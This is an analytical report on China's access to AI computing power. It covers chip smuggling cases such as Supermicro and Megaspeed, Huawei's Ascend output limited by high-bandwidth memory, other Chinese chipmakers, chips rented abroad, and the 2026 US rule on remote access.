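Price helps explain why firms risked buying smuggled chips. Chinese customers paid almost $18 billion for their H20s, or roughly $82,000 per H100e. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips between April and July 2025, when the H20 was off the market. Epoch AI estimates that this sum bought about 44,000 H100e, at $23,000 each. The estimate depends on an assumed mix of chips, but the price gap is too wide for that to matter much. Smuggled chips gave laboratories several times more computing power for pretraining per dollar than H20s, whose buyers were mostly paying for memory.

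### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. In the U.S. Department of Justice's press release on the indictment, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that the men directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for itself, and that the company then sent them to China in unmarked boxes. When inspectors came to see the servers, the defendants allegedly showed them non-working replicas.

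The intermediary spent $2.5 billion at Supermicro in 2024 and 2025, a figure that news reports give as the size of the smuggling scheme. Prosecutors have valued only one part of what reached China, at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that most of the intermediary's servers went there, so Epoch AI's model assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth did. The full $2.5 billion would be about 141,000 H100e, and the $510 million about 29,000. The $510 million shipment falls within the months covered by the Financial Times's $1 billion estimate, so adding the two figures may count some servers twice.

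Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea establishes Sun's guilt and is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China or whether the other two men, Liaw and Chang, took part. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

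Supermicro is not a defendant, and it has cut ties with all three men. In August 2026 it published the results of an investigation by its independent directors, which Asianet Newsable's *SMCI Clears Senior Management In Export Control Investigation* summarises. The directors found no evidence that current senior management knew of the scheme, or that the company had sold controlled products directly to known restricted parties. Both findings are narrow. The first does not cover Liaw, a former senior vice-president and board member who is no longer in management. The second does not rule out sales through an intermediary, which is how the alleged scheme worked. In Supermicro's favour, prosecutors allege that the defendants used false documents and replica servers to deceive the company's compliance staff.

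### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, but nobody has charged it with doing so. The suspicion began with a gap that Bloomberg reported in late 2025. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, but Nvidia's site checks found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as roughly 111,000 H100 equivalents, because most of them seem to be Blackwell chips. They may have been smuggled, but they could also have been in transit or at sites Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

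The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers that June, according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In a joint statement in November 2026, the two departments said 17 defendants had been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, but announced no charges against Megaspeed, as Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes. Malaysia is checking whether Megaspeed's local unit, SpeedMatrix, re-exported chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Singapore is separately investigating suspected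 fraud.

The most concrete evidence of banned hardware in China came at the end of November 2026. Bloomberg found serial numbers in Chinese financial documents for a system of 72 Blackwell chips at a data centre in Shanghai. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the system, traced the numbers to a shipment it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte's confirmation is more convincing because it went against the company's interest. Gigabyte has not named the customer or said whether Megaspeed was a customer.

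The data centre has links to the businesswoman who formerly controlled Megaspeed, but *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* points out that Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed had diverted the system. Seventy-two chips are also a tiny part of the missing 50,000. Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and several related companies in the same week because of the risk of diversion, which requires much less proof than a conviction.

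Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that its former head left in August 2025. Its main defence is a December 2025 statement, reported in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), that inspections and reviews by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia over six months found no evidence of illegal transfers. The statement predates the Shanghai discovery, and the Supermicro case shows that a clean inspection may prove little. Later testimony by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also casts doubt on it. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sale list after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

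Nvidia's account has also changed. In early November it still said that the previous year's investigation had "debunked" the claims about Megaspeed. A month later, in the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), its chief executive said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would continue to investigate. At the hearing, Huang conceded that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China, but said that this happened far down the supply chain and that Nvidia had no proof against Megaspeed.

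The New York Times reported that SpeedMatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the no-sale decision of June 2025, either directly from Nvidia or through third parties. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department gave it permission to ship, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

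## Chinese-made chips: design, manufacture and the memory shortage

Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments in November 2026, so Chinese laboratories have more reason than ever to buy from Chinese designers. China's difficulty is in manufacturing fast chips rather than designing them. In 2022 the Chinese company Biren announced the BR100, which on paper was slightly faster than Nvidia's new H100. Biren relied on TSMC to make the chip, but American restrictions closed that route and the BR100 never reached large-scale production (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). By late 2025 the worst shortage was of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

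### What makes a chip Chinese

A chip labelled Chinese-made can depend heavily on foreign parts. Huawei designed the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, but the most valuable parts were foreign in the samples opened by TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart. TechInsights found that TSMC had made the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. The memory was an older type of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

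TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in late 2020 because of American export controls, so Huawei obtained TSMC dies through front companies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, for SemiAnalysis) puts the total at more than 2.9 million. One suspected route was Sophgo, a Chinese chip company whose TSMC-made chips turned out to match Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC then halted shipments to Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities. It maintains that it followed the rules.

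TSMC's 2.9 million dies could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, which have one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two dies each. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs, the two years' shipments contained just under 2 million dies. Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million if a fifth of the chips failed in assembly.

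That does not prove that they did. Patel and colleagues think that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was also producing Ascend dies in quantity. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who argues for keeping the export controls, suggests in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that SMIC may have made few or none of the dies in the 910C. McGuire points out that Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, has a lower rated speed than the 910C, which would be odd if SMIC could already make the 910C in bulk.

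The origin of the parts matters a great deal for forecasting how many more 910Cs Huawei can build, because the TSMC dies and the foreign memory came largely from stocks that Huawei cannot easily replace. It makes no difference to a laboratory that already has the chips.

### From wafer to finished chip

A chip factory prints dozens of logic dies on each wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across. The most advanced printing machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC uses older machines, whose light prints coarser patterns, and adds processing steps to make finer ones. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Huawei phone chip and worked out one sequence of these steps. SMIC appears to print a pattern that repeats every 128 nanometres, then split it into lines 32 nanometres apart through further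 processing.

The process, N+3, packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, a process several generations old, but it is more complex and harder to control. TechInsights had already identified N+3 in the same phone chip (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025), so two separate laboratories agree that SMIC can ship it. In its study of Huawei, Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950 to use N+3 and puts the density of N+3 at about half that of the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chip.

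Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. It falls steeply with die size because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly across the wafer, doubling a die's area squares its yield. Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70 per cent of SMIC's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. By the same rule, the yield would be 35 per cent for a die of 400 square millimetres and 18 per cent for one of 665.

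Those are roughly the sizes of the dies in the Ascend 950 and the 910C. A wafer fits about 143 of the smaller dies or 80 of the larger, and on these assumptions about 50 of the small ones or 14 of the large ones would be good. SMIC can therefore make far more of the dies that the 950 needs, which is probably why Huawei accepted a slower chip (0.5 H100e, compared with 0.76 for the 910C). SMIC does not publish its yields, and designers can rescue some flawed dies by switching off the damaged parts.

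Memory companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking thin memory dies and connecting them with vertical wires. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is growing very fast, but from sales of ordinary memory. In November 2026 no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. CXMT had sent chip designers samples of HBM3E, a recent generation, but only 20 to 30 per cent of its output worked, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. In tests the samples performed more like the previous generation. These details come largely from anonymous sources.

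In the last stage, packaging, a company mounts the logic dies and the HBM side by side on a base with thousands of fine connections. A failure here can waste working dies and memory. Packaging is one of China's strengths because foreign chip companies have sent this work to firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades.

### Why memory sets the limit

Each 910C needs two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's possible output follows from whichever part runs out first:

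Finished 910Cs = packaging yield × the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (stacks ÷ 8)

If SMIC devoted 20,000 wafers a month to Ascend dies, with 80 dies a wafer and a yield of 49 per cent, it would produce 9.4 million good dies a year. That is less than half of the advanced wafer capacity that Patel and colleagues thought SMIC would have by the end of 2025, but the yield is generous, since Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's reported yields below 50 per cent. The table combines those dies with two amounts of memory, assuming that 70 per cent of chips survive packaging. The first is the two million stacks that Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in 2026. The second is the seven million they say Samsung rushed to China in December 2024, after Washington announced its HBM controls and before they took effect.

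| HBM stacks | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Finished chips | Dies used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 4.7 million | 250,000 | 175,000 | 0.5 million |
| 7 million | 4.7 million | 875,000 | 612,500 | 1.75 million |

Memory limits chip production in both cases, leaving most of the dies unused. Huawei would need 37.6 million memory stacks to use them all. Memory would still be the limit if the die yield were only 18 per cent, because SMIC would make about 3.4 million dies, enough for nearly twice as many chips as 7 million stacks allow.

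Patel and colleagues report that in the 2025 trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but not those on lithography machines or on access to TSMC. This suggests that China's negotiators saw memory as the more pressing constraint.

Huawei relied on stockpiled HBM to make its AI chips in 2025. Chinese companies had acquired about 13 million HBM stacks before the controls took effect, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of them. It estimates that Huawei made 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. If a fifth of the chips failed in packaging, production used 7.6 million of Huawei's 10.4 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs, which Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish in 2026. Patel and colleagues also start from 13 million, so an error in that number would affect both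 estimates.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The table groups them by the source of their memory. The last column multiplies the number of chips in each group by the chip's rated speed and adds up to about 870,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000.

| Memory | Chip | Units | H100e |
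|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

About two-fifths of this computing power depends on foreign memory, and only about a seventh comes from chips with Chinese HBM. By the same measure, Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is under 4 per cent of that, or 6 per cent at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range. Nvidia's production in this one year is about eight times ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute.

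The 750,000 figure is one of the less certain parts of the estimate because it comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units, but if both figures come from Huawei's own targets, the match is only weak evidence that the total is right.

Epoch AI calls its smuggling figure highly speculative. It treated unexplained jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory as smuggling, and converted the money into memory at $15 a gigabyte. Prices have since risen sharply. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker says the price of a unit of HBM3E rose from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. At close to that price, the same money would buy far less memory.

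The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM also look doubtful. Each would need four working stacks, or nearly a million in total, while CXMT was still sending out samples of HBM3E. Epoch AI also expects HBM from XMC in Wuhan, whose production line has been under construction since 2024 with no confirmed output. Some 950DTs exist. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* describes clusters of them in Shanghai and Shantou, but not whose memory they use. If none of the 240,000 arrived in 2026, Huawei's output would fall to about 760,000 H100e, or 3.3 per cent of Nvidia's. That would be a serious loss for Chinese buyers but would barely change the comparison with Nvidia.

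The estimates for 2025 were further apart. The US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips, people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000, and Patel and colleagues said 805,000. Part of the gap may come from what each counted, since counting only chips made from Chinese parts would give a far lower total than counting all Ascends. American officials also have an interest in showing that their controls work, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants to sell to China, said in 2025 that Chinese rivals were "very, very close". McGuire treated 800,000 as an extreme case and called it twice the highest public estimate, although Patel and colleagues had published their figure three months earlier.

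### How Huawei works around the shortage

Huawei's quickest way to ease the shortage was to use less HBM. It describes the memory in the 950PR, its chip for reading prompts, as its own HBM. Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to the kind used in phones, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the processor for HBM. The 950PR also reads memory half as fast as the 910C, which is consistent with that view. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM*, Huawei has not disclosed how it makes the memory. Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, and had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models. They were right about the shortage, but half of Huawei's estimated output now uses the slower memory for reading prompts,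 the one stage of inference that tolerates it.

That remedy does not help with chips that write answers. Huawei says it has brought forward the launch of its next such chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. But Stan, again citing The Information, reports that Huawei has told some customers that the chip will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Both Korean companies say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

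The same report describes how smugglers exploit the American rules, which ban exports of HBM on its own but restrict packaged chips according to their processors. One smuggler designs processors too weak for any data centre. Packaging companies outside China attach HBM to them, and the chips travel to Hong Kong and then into the mainland in luggage and car boots. Workshops there heat the packages, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack on the way. The account relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes. If the price of $4,000 a stack is right, it is a problem for buyers of the 960DT, whose 288 gigabytes would take eight of the larger HBM3E stacks, costing $32,000. Epoch AI assumes that an entire 950DT costs about $20,000.

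Huawei is also designing its own HBM. A 4,096-bit version, with twice as many data connections as the industry's HBM4 standard, is on the draft programme of a chip conference in February 2027. The manufacturer, yield and prospects for mass production are unknown, according to unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026).

Huawei also makes up for weak chips by building larger systems. Its CloudMatrix 384, for example, has the computing power of about 290 Nvidia H100s, compared with about 160 for a rack of 72 Nvidia B200s. But it uses 384 chips, more than five times as many, and 3,072 stacks of HBM, the scarcest part.

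The successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will connect up to 8,192 chips. Huawei cannot link that many chips to one another at full speed, so it arranges them in layers, with fast links between neighbours and slower, shared routes over longer distances. The design works best when software can divide a job so that most traffic stays between nearby chips. Mixture-of-experts models may suit it because engineers can spread a model's parts over many chips, so each chip holds less. Huawei has not published the network measurements that outsiders would need to judge the system's performance.

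Huawei's sales claims are plausible but hard to verify. The company says it has shipped more than 1,000 of these linked systems to over 370 customers, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. The systems use the 910C, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each held 384 chips, 1,000 systems would contain 384,000, well within the 653,000 910Cs that Patel and colleagues estimated for 2025 alone. Huawei did not name the customers or give the size of the systems.

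Software is a further handicap. Developers have described CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software, as unstable and poorly documented, and Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to keep their systems running. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C reached about 60 per cent of an H100's performance, below the 76 per cent that its rating implies. Huawei has since published much of CANN's code, and the 950 supports the style of programming that CUDA uses. Chinese laboratories also have a strong reason to help fix the software because they have few alternatives. According to *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026), DeepSeek has made the 950DT much faster at inference but still trains its large models on Nvidia chips. Huawei counts 5,270 monthly active developers, which is few for a company that hopes to replace Nvidia.

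In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic dies on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. SMIC cannot print much smaller transistors, but a second layer fits more of them into the same area and shortens the wires between them. Huawei is starting with phone chips, and says that partial stacking increased transistor density by 54 per cent in its 2026 model. Large AI chips are much harder to stack, partly because they give off far more heat. They are also more likely to contain defects. At Epoch AI's assumed defect rate, about half of all two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, compared with 1 or 2 per cent for stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies. Huawei plans its first Ascend with stacked logic for 2030, while Nvidia's first is due in 2028 on a denser process.

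### Other Chinese chipmakers

Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Biren also design AI chips. Cambricon's output is the easiest to estimate because the company publishes its sales. If every unit it sold in 2025 had been a Siyuan 590, its sales would have equaled 30,000 to 41,000 H100e. Patel and colleagues' figures for Huawei imply about 550,000 H100e that year. ByteDance is an important Cambricon customer. Patel and colleagues expect Huawei to move production to its own factories, which could let Cambricon obtain more of SMIC's capacity.

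Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of the AI computing power that Chinese designers produce. On that basis, Chinese designers together would make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, under 5 per cent of Nvidia's output. The smaller companies also compete with Huawei for Chinese HBM, so their purchases would often reduce Huawei's supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75 per cent in 2026 to 65 per cent in 2028.

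### The outlook to 2030

Huawei has published unusually detailed plans. The table compares them with Nvidia's B200 and Rubin, using figures from Epoch AI, *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* and Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*.

| Chip | Release | Peak 8-bit operations per second | H100e | Memory bandwidth (bytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1,000 trillion | 0.5 | 4.0 trillion |
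| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2,000 trillion | 1.0 | 9.6 trillion |
| Ascend 970 | Late 2028 | 4,000 trillion | 2.0 | 14.4 trillion |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7,200 trillion | 3.6 | 38.4 trillion |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 4,500 trillion | 2.3 | 8.0 trillion |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 17,500 trillion | 8.8 | 22 trillion |

If Huawei keeps to this schedule, it will come close to the B200's arithmetic speed about four years after Nvidia. It should pass the B200 in memory speed sooner, with the 960DT in 2027. SMIC's next process adds only about 20 per cent to transistor density, so most of the planned gains have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, which brings back the problem of yield.

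Epoch AI also projects how many chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that the wafers CXMT devotes to HBM will rise from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. With this memory, Huawei's output would grow from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to around 1 million in 2028, when Nvidia would be making nearly 100 million. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from about 3-fold to 9-fold. Measured by memory bandwidth rather than computing power, Huawei's 2028 output would be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's instead of 1 per cent. Even with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM, Huawei would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output in computing power. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates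 an output of 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, less than a fifth of Nvidia's projected 2028 output.

*Escape Velocity* (2026), by the analyst firm Futurum, is far more hopeful for China. It forecasts that SMIC will make 5-nanometre chips at commercial yields by the end of 2027, that CXMT will make HBM4 by 2028, and that American controls will then no longer hold back Chinese AI. Its main evidence is that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion in late 2025, and that CXMT's revenue grew 20-fold in under three years. But much of Huawei's growth depended on TSMC dies and Korean memory, and CXMT's came from ordinary memory, so neither trend shows that China can make HBM in volume. Futurum also relies on statements by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has an interest in arguing that the controls are futile.

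It makes a stronger case that China needs only enough chips to keep its own laboratories and services running if foreign supply stops, and does not have to match Nvidia. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* makes the same point. A million H100e a year might be enough to serve many users with efficient models, but it would not support several laboratories training at the American frontier. McGuire adds that demand for compute is growing faster than Huawei's output, so a supply that seems sufficient today may not be in 2028.

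CXMT's HBM yields in 2027 will be the best early test of these forecasts. The company plans limited production of HBM3E by the end of 2026 and plans to expand it the following year. It has been listed in Shanghai since July 2026, so large HBM sales should eventually appear in its accounts.

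## Computing power rented outside China

A Chinese laboratory can also use advanced chips through remote access, which means renting time on chips in a data centre outside China and using them over a network. Huawei's memory shortage and Beijing's import limits do not affect these chips, and a laboratory can rent types that Washington will not license for sale to China, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Until November 2026 the practice was largely lawful. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, called such rentals "perfectly legal", even in data centres inside the United States.

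### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

The definition of remote access depends on the customer neither owning nor importing the chips, and some arrangements come close to ownership.

If an American cloud company rents an entire cluster in Malaysia to one Chinese customer, the customer has remote access only, because the cloud company owns the chips and can lock the customer out. Exporting the chips to Malaysia may still have required a licence. Since 2023, American rules have required one for advanced chips exported for a company based in China, wherever the chips go. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS now applies that requirement when a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

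A Southeast Asian firm that buys chips only to serve one Chinese customer is harder to classify. On paper this is also remote access, but a customer that provided the money, chose the hardware and signed a contract for most of the chips' useful life has nearly everything a buyer has except legal title. Tan reports that many customers in the region sign for five to seven years. The 2023 requirement also covers chips that a Chinese company buys through someone else, so whether it applies here may depend on contracts and loan documents that outsiders rarely see. Such a firm could also ship its servers on to China, as American officials suspect Megaspeed of doing.

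A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary that rents chips is using remote access like any other customer. Buying them is not remote access, because the group then owns the chips. It is not smuggling into China either, even though engineers in Beijing might log in just as a renter would. The purchase needs an American licence, as BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026, which Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) summarises.

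### Documented arrangements

Chip counts are public for two deals. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. A month later, according to Tan, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Based on rated speeds, INF Tech's chips are equivalent to about 5,200 H100s and Tencent's to about 34,000.

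Tencent's price is about $35,000 per H100e, less than half of what Chinese customers paid for the same arithmetic power in H20s. Rent usually covers the building and electricity too, but Tencent won't own the chips when the deal ends. The deal shows why a company might prefer to rent even when it can legally buy weaker chips.

There is less evidence about the other large companies. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, but gives no chip counts. Press reports have described ByteDance as a major customer of the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, but this report has no chip count for that arrangement. At least eleven Chinese organisations with links to the state have sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services, but this does not show that they obtained it. The total compute that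 Chinese companies rent abroad is much less certain than the size of the INF Tech and Tencent deals.

### Whether rented chips are good for training

Distance is not much of an obstacle to using rented chips abroad. A laboratory has to send its training text only once. Ten trillion words, roughly 60 trillion bytes, would take about 13 hours over a line that carries 10 billion bits a second. After that, the chips exchange results mainly with each other. Distance would be a serious problem if a single training run were split between a cluster in Malaysia and one in China, because the chips would repeatedly sit idle until results arrived from the other cluster. For inference, distance adds only a short delay. A signal takes at least 45 milliseconds to travel through a cable from Beijing to Singapore and back, about as long as the H100 in this report's earlier example takes to write two tokens.

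Data rules matter more, because Chinese law restricts exports of personal data. Abroad, a company can train on public text or serve foreign customers more easily than it can process Chinese users' conversations. Tan thinks Chinese firms probably prefer to rent in countries other than the United States because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

A laboratory that lost access to chips rented abroad could copy a half-trained model to China, but it might not have enough chips there to finish the run. A company that uses rented chips abroad to serve its users would need replacements at once.

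Analysts disagree about how much training depends on rented chips. Tan thinks Alibaba and ByteDance have relied mainly on them for their most advanced models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in an article by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that limits on remote access would greatly affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expects the effect to vary. He says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. None of the three supports his view with chip counts for the laboratories he names.

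INF Tech's 2,300 chips are about a fifteenth of what it would need to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 90 days, assuming 40 per cent utilisation. Tan also reports an argument that individual renters have too few chips to matter, because INF Tech could adapt an existing frontier model but has "orders of magnitude" too few chips to train a new one. This overstates the shortfall. INF Tech's chips would take almost four years to complete the Grok 4-sized run, but less than five months for a run a tenth of that size. Tencent's 15,000 chips could complete the larger run in seven months and the smaller one in three weeks, so the Tencent deal is big enough for serious pretraining, though nothing public shows what Tencent uses the chips for.

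### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS controls exports of goods, software and technology. It had long advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the seller sends the customer none of these things. Its October 2023 rule covered chips exported to third countries "for" Chinese companies but did not expressly mention renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, and data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have introduced some limits on cloud access, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it.

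The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would count remote access as an export, giving BIS power over cloud services, including those that run on chips in the United States. The House passed it in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a company blog. The Senate has not passed it, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. A 2024 version also passed the House but stalled in the Senate.

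In mid-November 2026 the administration acted without the new law when BIS issued a rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). WilmerHale reads the announcement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. It also notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because BIS thought it needed the extra power.

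The rule is meant to avoid the problem by regulating the chips instead of the service. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, explains that whether a chip's export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country requires a licence depends on what the data centre will do with it. For new shipments this is close to ordinary export control. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had already attached a similar condition to sales of the H200, requiring Chinese buyers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

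The legal argument is weaker for chips already installed abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies, the rule treats the change of use as a transfer, even though no chip moves or changes hands. If the data centre was already serving them, the use has not changed either. WilmerHale notes that the rule requires such operators to get a licence without identifying which prohibition the licence would lift.

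BIS also says that rentals in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute have needed a licence since 2023, and it asks anyone who broke that requirement to come forward. National Law Review calls this a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes BIS's claims about earlier deployments as "contestable". Both are written by lawyers, whose clients have an interest in the answer. But BIS's own earlier advice supports them, so "largely lawful" is still a fair description of the practice before November 2026.

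### What the rule covers

In its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The control applies to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. The table lists the parts relevant to rented compute.

| Situation | What requires a licence | Main exception |
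|---|---|---|
| Data centres anywhere outside the United States | Supplying advanced chips to a data centre that gives these companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or starting to give such access later | Systems used only for commercial recommendations |
| Data centres that gave such access before the rule | Continuing after 17 February 2027 | The same |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Supplying advanced chips, whoever uses them | Recipients with an American parent company, if the supplier reports monthly |

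Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 1,979 times 8, or 15,832, so the threshold of 12 million TPP is 758 H100e. Like the H100-equivalent, TPP doesn't account for memory. INF Tech's chips total about seven times the threshold and Tencent's 45 times.

BIS says in its summary that the restrictions will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, but the threshold is far below the computing power needed to train them. At 40 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s would take 26 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. The limit will therefore catch many companies that rent chips to run models or adapt existing ones. Later in the document, BIS also names running models as a concern.

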